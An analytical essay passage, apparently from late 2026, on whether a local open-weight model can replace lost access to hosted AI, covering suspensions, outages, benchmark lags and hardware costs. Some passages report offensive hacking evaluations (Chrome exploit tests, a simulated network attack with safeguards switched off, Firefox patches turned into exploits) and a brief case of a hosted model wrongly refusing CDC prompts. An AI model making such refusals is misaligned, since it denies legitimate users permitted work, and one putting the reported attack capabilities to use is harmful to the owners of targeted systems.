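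The government wanted time to test the model's security before a broad release. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users" and shouldn't become the default, but it went along because it saw this as the surest way to a broad release within weeks. The Commerce Department approved the launch after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had run more tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, thirteen days after announcing it. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, but it had just seen the government shut down a rival's newest model, so refusing would have carried obvious risks.

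This was also gatekeeping, because 20 customers had GPT-5.6 while everyone else had to wait. But nobody lost anything they were already using. A person can't insure against not yet having a better tool, and a local model could not have replaced GPT-5.6 anyway.

### Customers whom companies turn away

AI companies also restrict access themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell their services in some countries, including China and Russia. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its exclusion to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from such countries. It argued that those firms could come under legal pressure to share data or to help foreign military and intelligence services. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore that had built its work around Claude therefore lost every Claude model at once, with no date for getting them back. Unlike the June suspension, this is a loss that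 an open-weight model could really remedy.

Governments sometimes restrict AI services in their own countries. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, partly because ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes.

Some companies vet users before helping with the most sensitive work. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in August the company began offering two tiers of cybersecurity help, called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, to "approved defenders" working on systems they have permission to test. Companies vet users because the same technique can serve an attacker or a defender, and the text of a request often doesn't reveal which one is asking. A security consultant who fails or refuses the vetting loses only this capability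 and can still use ChatGPT.

Honest users can lose a capability when a model refuses their requests by mistake. This is one of the few cases in which a weaker model can be more useful than a stronger one. The California court mentions that in 2025 the standard commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Hugging Face solved a similar problem while investigating a break-in by turning to an open-weight model.

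Anthropic shut out Americans after the June order only because it couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. Better identity checks would let it cut off only foreigners if another such order came. That would spare most of its American customers, but fewer influential people would then press the government to relent, so foreigners might wait longer to regain access.

If gatekeeping affects the lawyer, it will most likely be through a closed account. OpenAI says it may review a user's related conversations after suspicious activity, to distinguish persistent misuse from legitimate security work. Such a review could go wrong for a lawyer who defends people accused of fraud and keeps pasting in fraudulent emails. These closures affect one customer at a time and seldom make the news, so they are easy to undercount. They can also be more disruptive than the suspension of a single model, because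 the user loses access to all of the company's models and perhaps to her stored work.

### Retirements, outages and prices

Companies often retire models. OpenAI publishes a shutdown schedule for developers whose software uses its models. On 11 December 2026 it will shut down GPT-5, released in August 2025, and o3, released in April 2025. It announced both shutdowns six months ahead and named a replacement for each. The versions of GPT-4o due to shut down in January 2027 will have been available for more than two years. OpenAI removes models from ChatGPT sooner. It removed GPT-5.1 in March 2026, about four months after releasing it.

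OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires less. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are getting three months, from 14 October to 14 January, and OpenAI's schedule lists no special reason for the shorter notice. Notice for preview models can be as short as two weeks.

All this is ordinary business risk. Everyone else loses the retired model too, except possibly developers who pay for dedicated computers, and OpenAI says it regularly replaces old models with safer and more capable ones. For the lawyer, the replacement will probably write better chronologies. Retirement does more damage to people who need a model to behave exactly as it did last year, which was Provos's complaint. It also hurts customers who have trained their own versions of a model, because those shut down along with the original. From 6 January 2027,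 even OpenAI's existing customers won't be able to start training new versions through its self-service system.

OpenAI is scheduled to switch off whisper-1, its hosted version of the speech model Whisper, on 26 February 2027. But OpenAI also published Whisper's weights, and MacWhisper, the program V Buckenham uses for transcripts, runs the model on the user's own computer. People who have MacWhisper can keep transcribing as before after the hosted version shuts down.

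Outages are by far the most common way people lose access. On 28 April 2026, one affected Claude's website, programming tools and government service for 78 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026). In July, ChatGPT failed worldwide for more than an hour, according to Slížek's *ChatGPT měl celosvětový výpadek, trval více než hodinu*. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) recorded 4 hours and 24 minutes of raised error rates, though only some users noticed. When ChatGPT went down on 3 September, Claude, Gemini and Grok also had disruptions, according to Chowdhury's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT down, millions locked out from the AI chatbot* (2026), so a second hosted account would have been less help than usual that day.

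Anthropic (2026) reported 98.82% uptime for the Claude website in the 90 days to 10 June 2026, equivalent to about 25 hours of downtime, or two hours a week. For the 90 days to 26 August, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.36% uptime, equivalent to about 14 hours of downtime.

Anthropic evidently doesn't count the withdrawal of one model as downtime in these figures, since the second period includes the whole Fable 5 suspension, which took up about a fifth of it. Outside trackers can overstate downtime. Pingoru's *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026) shows an open incident during 51% of all hours in June, but it includes incidents of any severity, and the website was plainly not down for half the month. Pingoru's monthly counts suggest an improvement, from 44 incidents in July to 9 in September.

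Most people can wait out an outage. A local model helps only if the work can't wait two hours and the owner has already installed and tested the model.

Companies also change prices and allowances, as subscribers found when Fable 5 returned. This is a business risk unless a company singles out particular customers, and a price rise at least leaves customers time to compare alternatives.

### When the service works but other people can read it

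A user can lose confidentiality while keeping access to a hosted model. To use Fable 5, customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic admits that it loses business because of this but says it needs the data to study attempts to get past the safeguards. A lawyer who has promised a client that no outside company will store the client's papers can't use Fable 5 to work on them, even though she has access to the model. During the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI told the government which organizations were taking part.

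Governments can also demand stored conversations, usually to investigate crimes, and companies generally have to comply with a valid order. Several companies publish counts of these demands. OpenAI reported dozens for the second half of 2024, when ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users. The number has presumably grown since, and American companies may report secret national-security demands only in broad ranges, if at all. The chance of disclosure is still tiny for a randomly chosen user. It is much higher for a dissident or a suspect, so the average is a poor estimate of the risk for the people who worry most.

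### How often, and for how long

Outages happen every month and usually last minutes or hours. Providers also eventually retire every model permanently, nearly always announcing it months ahead. Outages and retirements make up most of the losses of access an ordinary user will notice, and neither involves anyone deciding who gets access.

The rate of government intervention is much harder to estimate. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the June order the first to end general access to a model, and ChatGPT came out four years ago. If such orders arrive at random and at a steady rate, one order in four years is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from one every 160 years to nearly three every two years.

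The rate probably isn't steady either. Models are getting better at hacking, which gives governments more reason to step in. But if officials test models before release, as they did with GPT-5.6, they may find problems in time to delay a launch and have less need to suddenly withdraw a model that people already use.

How long people went without access is better known. Users waited thirteen days for GPT-5.6, about nineteen for Fable 5 and about four weeks for ChatGPT in Italy. The longer exclusions apply to particular groups. They have lasted nine months for Claude at the Pentagon and more than a year for Chinese-owned companies. In these cases, no ordinary customer in a country that the companies serve lost every hosted model for more than a few hours.

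Premise 1 is therefore true, but most people mainly face losses of access that are short, partial or announced in advance. The premise is much stronger for people who might be barred by a rule because of their nationality, employer or line of work, and for anyone with a deadline that can't slip by a few hours.

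## How much of a lost service a local model can replace

Premise 2 requires a local model to replace enough of what its owner has lost. People who describe open-weight models as a few months behind usually mean the best ones, such as Moonshot's Kimi models, which need a server. The lawyer's laptop runs a much smaller model. Her coverage gap therefore has two parts. The open-weight gap is the difference between the best hosted model and the best open-weight model, and the size gap is the difference between the best open-weight model and the best one that fits on her laptop.

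### The two gaps in test scores

The testing company Artificial Analysis gives models the same set of tests and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score, 65. In Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open-weight models from the same month, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 33 and GLM-5.3 32. The best model on that list that a good personal computer can run was Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, with 20. Kimi K3.1 Pro was therefore 19 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 (the open-weight gap), and Qwen3.8 27B was another 26 points behind Kimi (the size gap).

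Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, scores well above other open-weight models. An organization whose server could hold only GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, would have a model that scores about half as high as Fable 5.2. A user who lost Anthropic's models but kept an OpenAI account would do better than with either open-weight model. Even GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has already replaced, scores 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

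Alibaba has since released Qwen4-35B-A3B, the lawyer's model. Artificial Analysis rates it on a different scale, the Progress Index, which estimates a model's ability from its results across all the company's tests. It scored 300 in the company's *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, level with Inkling 2 Mini from Thinking Machines. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released in the spring at almost exactly the same size, has 260. Among the server-sized models in *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 341 and GLM-5.3 had 323. Small models therefore gained about 40 points in well under a year and are still about 40 points behind the best open-weight model.

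Scores like these depend heavily on the choice of tests. In August, Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026) called the model "truly astonishing" because it came within one point of GLM-5.2, which is 28 times its size. Two weeks later the best hosted model, Fable 5.1, scored 66 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), 14 points more than Qwen, which can run on a good laptop. Artificial Analysis then revised the index twice, replacing some of its tests with harder ones. The same Qwen model, which Alibaba hadn't changed, scored 34 by late October and 20 by mid-November, when it was 45 points behind the best hosted model.

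Easy tests make models look alike because all of them get most of the answers right. Very hard tests can understate a small model's usefulness, since it can fail nearly all of them and still be good at ordinary work. The November index includes research-level physics and scientific work done on the command line. The lawyer's chronologies have little in common with either, so the August figure may be the better guide for her.

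The disagreement matters more for someone deciding whether to buy a server. In the talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that a single gaming card would run a model of GLM-5.2's class in roughly 18 months. Such a model already existed according to the August scores, but in the November scores Qwen3.8 27B was 12 points below GLM-5.2's successor, which suggests Osman was right to expect a wait.

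### How to compute a lag in months

A score of 46 means little to anyone who doesn't know the tests, so researchers often convert the difference into time. The simplest method is to pick a score and measure the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight model to do so. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, so the lag on those tests was about 4.3 months.

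*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, repeats this calculation across 17 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way. For most of them, it measures the time between a closed model passing each five-percentage-point mark and an open-weight model doing the same, which yields about 110 measurements.

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Epoch compared the models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it measured the time since the best closed model was last not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated all the scores many times from random samples of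 the test results, and treated the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

That rule is generous. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. A third method divides the average gap over the period, 8 points, by the frontier's rate of progress. Epoch AI found that rate to be 14 points a year since late 2024, which makes the lag about seven months. "Four months behind" and "seven months behind" can therefore both be fair descriptions of the same models.

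The gap between open-weight and closed models has probably not narrowed overall. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated it at three months, or about 7 points. More recent estimates each cover a single skill. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture, and six to seven months in October 2026 on hacking.

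A lag can only be measured once an open-weight model has caught up, so none of these figures cover leads that still stand. Nobody knows yet how long Fable 5.2's lead will last. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 just 3.4 months after OpenAI released it. But Fable 5 was already on sale with a score of 60, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2, and the 3.4 months did not include the time needed to close that gap.

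### The lag on a single machine

Epoch AI last estimated the lag for models on consumer hardware in August 2025, when it found that a single top gaming card could run models that matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use might be somewhat longer.

Epoch's later scores allow a rough update. The hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the family Vitalik Buterin runs on his laptop, came out in late February 2026 and scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3 was the first closed model to pass that score, in April 2025, so the lag was a little over ten months. When the Qwen model came out, the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, had 148.2 and the best closed one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 156.6. The small Qwen model was thus 3.3 points behind the best open-weight model, and the best open-weight model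 was 8.4 points behind the best closed one. In Artificial Analysis's November scores, the gap between the small model and the best open-weight model was the larger of the two. Epoch's range for the small Qwen model, 141 to 151, is too wide to settle which index is right.

Other scores give shorter lags. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* reports that in April 2026 Artificial Analysis found two models of about 30 billion parameters comparable to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. In August, Qwen3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.4, released in March, then Qwen3.8 27B was only five or six months behind. Five to ten months is a reasonable range for the tests these models do well on, though the lag is probably longer for the hardest tests.

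### What the figures leave out

Developers choose which results to publish, so their benchmarks can make the gap between open-weight and closed models look smaller than it is. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks when it announced Kimi K3 in July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 19 on which K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5. A week after the announcement, British and American government testers found K3 far behind the best closed models at hacking.

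Developers can also train towards a test, either deliberately or by accident when its questions leak into the training data. This is easier when the questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on benchmarks whose questions are at least partly secret. It speculates that the lag is longer still in real work, because large companies with closed models learn from many business customers and care less about benchmark scores.

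Some of the difference may come from the testing itself. Several testers run open-weight models on other companies' servers to keep their questions away from the developers, and those servers sometimes run the models badly. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the secret benchmarks, and this access could make closed models look better than they are. Eight to ten months may therefore be somewhat too long, but these faults probably don't explain all of the difference.

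A home computer may not reproduce the published score either. Most current models can write out long reasoning before they answer, and the user can choose how much. In Artificial Analysis' *小規模オープンウェイトAIモデルの比較(4B~40B)*, from October, Qwen3.8 27B scored 34 at its highest reasoning setting, 28 at medium, 26 at low and 20 with reasoning off. An owner who turns reasoning off because the computer is slow loses 14 points from the top score, which is more than the difference between many rival models.

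Quantization can also reduce quality, though the loss is smallest when the developer has planned for it. Willison quotes the programmer Awni Hannun, who ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking on two Mac Studio computers with "no loss in quality" because Moonshot had trained it to work with four-bit weights. Quantizing a model after training is riskier. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model for the most expensive MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 on the Intelligence Index between May 2024 and May 2026, while the laptop's memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. To fit in that memory, the later model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, needed many of its weights rounded to about two bits. Artificial Analysis mostly tests models through hosted services, so the 47 probably belongs to a less compressed version. The article also describes the rise as a doubling of intelligence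 every 10.7 months, but a score of 20 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 10.

Small differences in reliability between models matter more on long tasks. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 22%. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, which reduces the gap, but the better model is usually better at that too.

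The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pattern in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports how models did on 70 short hacking tasks and in attacks on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and it can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a hacking skill or lost track of what it was doing.

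Finally, a benchmark usually gives every model the tools it needs. If the lawyer hasn't replaced the web search and other tools that came with her hosted service, her model will do worse than its score suggests, particularly on questions about recent events. A careful owner can set up most of these tools in advance, as Buterin did, but web search still needs the internet.

### Six kinds of work

The table gives a rough judgement for six kinds of work as of early December 2026. "One machine" means a good laptop, or a desktop with one gaming card, running a model of about 30 billion parameters. "Server-sized" means models like GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

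| Work | One machine | Server-sized open-weight model | Hosted frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Good enough for most letters and summaries if the user supplies the facts | Good, with wider knowledge | Best, though often by little |
| Translation | Usable between major languages | Probably close to hosted models | Safest for rare languages and exact legal wording |
| Searching private documents | Finds and summarizes passages, but misses some | Better at combining scattered evidence | Best, but still often incomplete |
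| Routine coding | Small changes under close supervision | Most everyday work | Everyday work with less supervision |
| Long autonomous software work | Unreliable | Finishes some jobs and stalls on others | Much the most reliable |
| Security research | Reading code and logs | Real attacks on some targets | Far ahead, where the company permits the work |

*Drafting.* The evidence here is thin, because none of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's November index measures ordinary letter-writing. Buterin found his laptop's model good at summaries and proofreading, and newer models of the same size score much higher. A person normally reads a draft before sending it, so a clumsy sentence takes a minute to fix. Invented facts are more dangerous. Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (April 2026) found the best open-weight models only six points behind overall, but much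 further behind on factual knowledge and on avoiding made-up answers. Small models have less room to store facts, so this weakness is likely to be worse on a laptop. The lawyer can safely ask hers to turn her notes into a letter to a client, but not to find cases that support her argument.

*Translation.* Buterin was satisfied with his local model for this too, but one user's impression is weak evidence of how well a model would translate, for example, a Hungarian lease. Quality varies by language, and a reader who doesn't know the language can't spot the errors. The lawyer could have the model translate a document for which she already has a professional translation, then compare the two. A local model is probably good enough for understanding an incoming letter, but she would want a human translator for a contract that someone will sign, even if she still had Fable 5.2.

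*Searching private documents.* The lawyer's chronology is an example of this task, for which people often want privacy. If the papers fit within the model's limit on input length, she can give it the whole file. With a larger archive, a separate program finds the passages that seem relevant and passes only those to the model, so the model can't use anything the search missed.

Even the best hosted models are far from perfect at it. In a test called GDP.pdf, models answer professional questions using 100 documents totaling 4,592 pages, and get credit only if they satisfy every criterion the experts set. GPT-6 Astra had the best result in early September, 33.2%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A model can score this low while satisfying most of the criteria. There are about 13 per document, so a model that satisfied 92% of them, with its misses scattered at random, would fully pass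 only a third of the time. But one missing item can matter a great deal in a chronology. The lawyer has to check the result whichever model she uses, and a weaker model mainly gives her more to correct.

Open-weight models have come closest to the frontier in routine coding. *Prediction*, an earlier analysis by the AI company Doubleword, covers 18 measures. The average lag across them stayed just under five months for the whole period, but the lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two. In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same programming jobs as closed models.

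A programmer using a model that runs on a single machine has to stay involved. One commenter on *How far behind are open models?* pays for Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes uses Qwen3.6 27B instead, because having to supervise it closely keeps them understanding the code while it still does much of the boring work. This is sensible, at least for an experienced programmer. Someone who can't program and relies on a hosted model to build entire applications would lose much more if they had to switch to a local one, because they couldn't supervise it.

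In *long autonomous software work*, the user gives an agent a goal and returns hours later. An overall score can hide how far open-weight models trail at this work. In Artificial Analysis's April comparison, the leading ones were only six points behind on the index, but they solved 43% to 46% of the tasks in a test of programming through a terminal, against 61% for the closed leader. Because errors compound over a long task, this is the kind of work for which a model on one machine is least likely to be an adequate substitute. If a company depends on agents working overnight, a local backup would let its programmers continue only at a slower pace, with a person checking each stage.

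Repeated attempts can recover some of the loss when a program can check the result. An open-weight model that finishes a job one time in ten is still useful if the owner can run it 20 times and have the program discard the failures. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developer's prices, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. But many long jobs have no reliable automatic check, and each attempt may take hours on a home computer.

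*Security research.* Government testers have measured this more carefully than any other skill on the list. CAISI, the US centre that also tested GPT-5.6, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, though well below the strongest closed American models. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two agencies then gave models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and asked for working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, including partial credit. K3 never reached the most serious level, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later reported a score of 100% on the same benchmark.

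K3 did better on the simulated network than those results might suggest. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards. An ordinary customer whose hosted model refuses the work can't use that extra ability, which is why Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during its break-in.

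A weaker model can also be strong enough for a particular job. The security firm Irregular ran K3 on hardware it controlled, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes strong results on bounded tasks, including attacks that started from partial access. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. These models all need a server. On one machine, an investigator can expect help with reading logs and explaining suspicious code, but help with finding and exploiting new flaws is much less certain. Specialized models may help, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* mentions Cisco's Antares family, which looks for vulnerabilities in code.

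### When last year's ability is enough

Optimists about local models can accept nearly all of these figures. If the lag stays at about ten months, the owner of one good computer can always run a model roughly as good as the best hosted models of ten months before. Today that means the hosted models of early 2026, which companies were already selling for professional work. Next December it should mean something like today's best hosted models. This requires that developers keep publishing new models and that the owner keep updating.

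Optimism about local models is justified for work with a fixed standard. A chronology is good enough if its dates are correct and nothing important is missing, and a small program is good enough if it runs and passes its tests. Once a local model can meet that standard, it remains good enough for the work even as frontier models improve. A lawyer who was satisfied with a hosted model's chronologies last winter has good reason to expect similar ones from a local model now or soon, although she should test this on a real file.

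Other work is competitive, so the value of a model depends on which models other people have. A freelance programmer bidding against people who have Fable 5.2 must match their prices and deadlines. A company defending its network needs to find flaws before attackers do. For them, a local model that would have been remarkable last year may be worth little.

A constant lag in months can also hide a growing gap in capability. On Epoch's index, models that don't reason before they answer have improved by about 6 points a year, and at that pace a ten-month lag would mean a gap of 5 points. At the frontier's current pace of 14 points a year, the same lag means a gap of almost 12. These comparisons also leave out some of the strongest models, because the companies that built them haven't released them. If AI speeds up its own development, local models could stay ten months behind while the gap in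 capability keeps growing. That would be a serious problem for competitive work, but a local model that can produce a correct chronology could still do so.

Which reading applies also depends on who else has lost access. In a general outage, the lawyer's opponents lose their hosted models too, and a local model puts her ahead of anyone without one. If a company closes only her account, her opponents keep theirs. She might still finish an adequate chronology on her laptop, but her opponents could raise in court a contradiction between two witness statements that their model found and hers missed.

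## What the hardware costs and how fast it runs

Premise 3 is that the cost of keeping a local model is bearable. Most of that cost is the computer, and two figures on its specification sheet largely determine what it can do. The amount of memory limits which models it can hold, and the memory bandwidth (how many gigabytes the processor can read from memory each second) limits how fast they generate text. A buyer can estimate each limit with one line of arithmetic.

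### How much memory a model needs

A computer has to hold all of a model's weights in memory to run it at full speed. Eight bits make a byte, so the weights need roughly:

*gigabytes of memory = billions of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8*

A model with 30 billion parameters takes about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, and a model with a trillion takes about 500. At 16 bits they would take 60 gigabytes and 2 terabytes.

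Real files are usually somewhat larger than the formula gives, because they include scaling factors for the rounded weights and developers often leave the most sensitive weights at higher precision. By the formula, Meta's Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model with 816 billion parameters, should take 408 gigabytes at 4 bits. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* puts it at about 493 gigabytes. A buyer should therefore allow about a fifth more.

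The computer also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text. For each token of input, the program stores some intermediate results so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. A dense model with 64 layers that stores two lists of 1,024 numbers per layer, at 16 bits per number, needs about a quarter of a megabyte per token. That is very little for a short question, but a client file of 100,000 tokens, about 150 to 200 pages, would take 26 gigabytes, which is more than the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model. Many recent models need several times less, because only some of their layers store results for every token.

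The lawyer's model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, has 35 billion main parameters, which need about 17.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Its lookup table needs another 10 gigabytes, but a program uses only a few entries at a time, so in principle it could leave the table on disk. With a long client file and her other software open, the lawyer would be comfortable with 48 gigabytes of memory and might manage with 32.

### How fast it can answer

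To produce one token, the processor has to read every active weight from memory. It can do the arithmetic faster than the memory can supply the weights, so for a single user the reading sets the limit:

*maximum tokens per second = gigabytes per second of bandwidth ÷ gigabytes of active weights*

A dense model of 15 gigabytes can produce at most 40 tokens per second on a machine with 600 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. An expensive laptop can reach that bandwidth. Apple (2026) specifies up to 614 gigabytes per second for its M5 Max chip, which it sells in the MacBook Pro, and 1,200 for the M5 Ultra, which it sells only in a desktop.

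Forty tokens per second is several times faster than most people read, and a two-page chronology would take about half a minute. But if the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the lawyer waits another four minutes.

A mixture of experts can be much faster, because the processor reads only the active weights for each token. Shvartsman's *Your AI Stack Is Rented* gives figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an older Alibaba model that uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters per token. At 4 bits the processor reads about 1.65 gigabytes per token, so the ceiling at 600 gigabytes per second rises from 40 tokens per second to about 360. Real programs run well below that ceiling because other overheads start to matter. The full model still takes up 15 gigabytes of memory.

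The difference is greater for large models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. It can answer about as fast as a dense model with 32 billion parameters, but it needs about 31 times as much memory. *Local Models Within Reach* (2026), an enthusiastic essay by a developer of AI agents, says that "active parameters, not total parameters, are the resource that matters". This is true of speed, but the price of the computer also depends on the memory needed to hold all the parameters.

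Long texts also slow the answer down, because the processor has to read the working memory as well as the weights for each token. With the dense model and the 100,000-token file, it reads 41 gigabytes per token instead of 15, which lowers the maximum speed from 40 tokens per second to about 15.

Before it answers, the program has to process the input. It handles many input tokens each time it reads the weights, so arithmetic speed usually limits this step. O'Reilly says that local models start answering very quickly because there is no queue and no network, which is true for short questions. A computer that processes 1,000 input tokens per second would need 100 seconds to get through the lawyer's file before it began to answer. Bandwidth alone can therefore be a poor guide to speed for work like hers. The M5 Max has only about 12% more bandwidth than the M4 Max, but Apple measured it processing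 input up to 3.9 times as fast.

A model that doesn't fit in memory can still run slowly if the program keeps fetching weights from disk. One commentator in *Mac Studio 2026* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of reactions to Apple's new computers, expects about 17 tokens per second from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on a basic Mac mini with 16 gigabytes of memory. The formula gives a ceiling of about 80 for that machine, but the model's weights are larger than its memory. Seventeen tokens per second is still usable for short answers.

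### What happened to memory prices

Memory became far more expensive in 2026, mostly because of AI. Data centres need a kind of memory that is stacked beside the processor. *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026) cites a Micron executive's estimate that a gigabyte of this stacked memory takes about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. The three companies that make nearly all advanced memory have moved capacity to the stacked kind because it is more profitable, which leaves less memory for other buyers.

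The chip in Rojas's title holds 8 gigabits, or one gigabyte, and its price had risen for 19 months in a row. At $27.50 per gigabyte, each additional billion parameters at 4 bits needs about $14 worth of memory. Morales (2026), in *DDR5 laptop memory prices surge 6X in 12 months*, cites the laptop maker Schenker for the sixfold increase. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* gives an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that revenue from this kind of memory rose 369% in a year while shipments rose only about 4%. That implies an average price about four and a half times as high as a year earlier.

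Apple's prices also rose. In March 2025, a Mac Studio desktop with 512 gigabytes of memory cost $9,499. Apple withdrew that option in March 2026 and the 256-gigabyte one by May. In October it brought back the 512-gigabyte option in a newer model for $22,299, as Miller (2026) reported in *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. TechRadar calculates that the memory upgrade now costs 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as in 2025.

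Memory prices are still rising, though more slowly than before. The research firm TrendForce forecast a rise of 10% to 15% for the last quarter of 2026, after forecasting 90% to 95% for the first. Schenker expects the shortage to last through 2027, and according to Rojas, the consultancy Deloitte expects no meaningful new factory capacity until 2029 or 2030. *Local Models Within Reach* argued in the spring that memory prices were returning to normal and that computers with 64 or 128 gigabytes would soon be cheaper, which was a reasonable hope but turned out to be wrong.

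### Four levels of spending

The table gives one example at each level. Where the owner has to buy something, the prices are from October and November 2026. The last column allows some room for working memory.

| Level | Price | Memory | Bandwidth | What fits at about 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing laptop with 16 GB | Nothing extra | 16 GB | About 120 GB/s on a basic Apple M4 | A model of about 8 billion parameters |
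| One graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090 | $6,599, plus a PC | 32 GB | About 1,800 GB/s | About 30 billion |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | About $9,500 | 256 GB | 1,200 GB/s | About 350 billion |
| Two Mac Studios, M5 Ultra | $44,598 | 1,024 GB | 1,200 GB/s each | Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion |

*An existing laptop* costs nothing extra, but most laptops can't run the models of about 30 billion parameters whose scores make local AI look good. Shvartsman recommends models of 4 to 8 billion parameters for normal laptops. Scott writes in *Meta shipped Muse Glimmer, a 30B model that runs offline* that the model needs 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory in practice, and concludes that "your average work laptop sits this one out". So if the lawyer's laptop has 16 gigabytes, her backup will be either much weaker than Qwen4-35B-A3B or slow.

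She could instead buy a small desktop. Daring Fireball's *Memory and Storage Configurations and Pricing for the New Mac Minis* (2026) lists a Mac mini with 48 gigabytes of memory at $2,300, and a faster Mac Studio with the same memory and the M5 Max at $2,800. Either would hold her model comfortably.

*A graphics card* is faster but has less memory. The RTX 5090 reads its memory at 1,800 gigabytes per second, so it can run a dense model of 30 billion parameters at 120 tokens per second at most, three times the limit of the M5 Max. But it has only 32 gigabytes of memory and has to be installed in a PC. In September it disappeared from American online shops, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* found resellers asking up to $9,500. By mid-November it was back in stock, with prices starting at $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock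 returns to Newegg with 21 models*. That is still more than three times Nvidia's list price. Prices of cheaper cards have risen too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that the lowest in-stock prices in ten countries rose 35% overall in three months.

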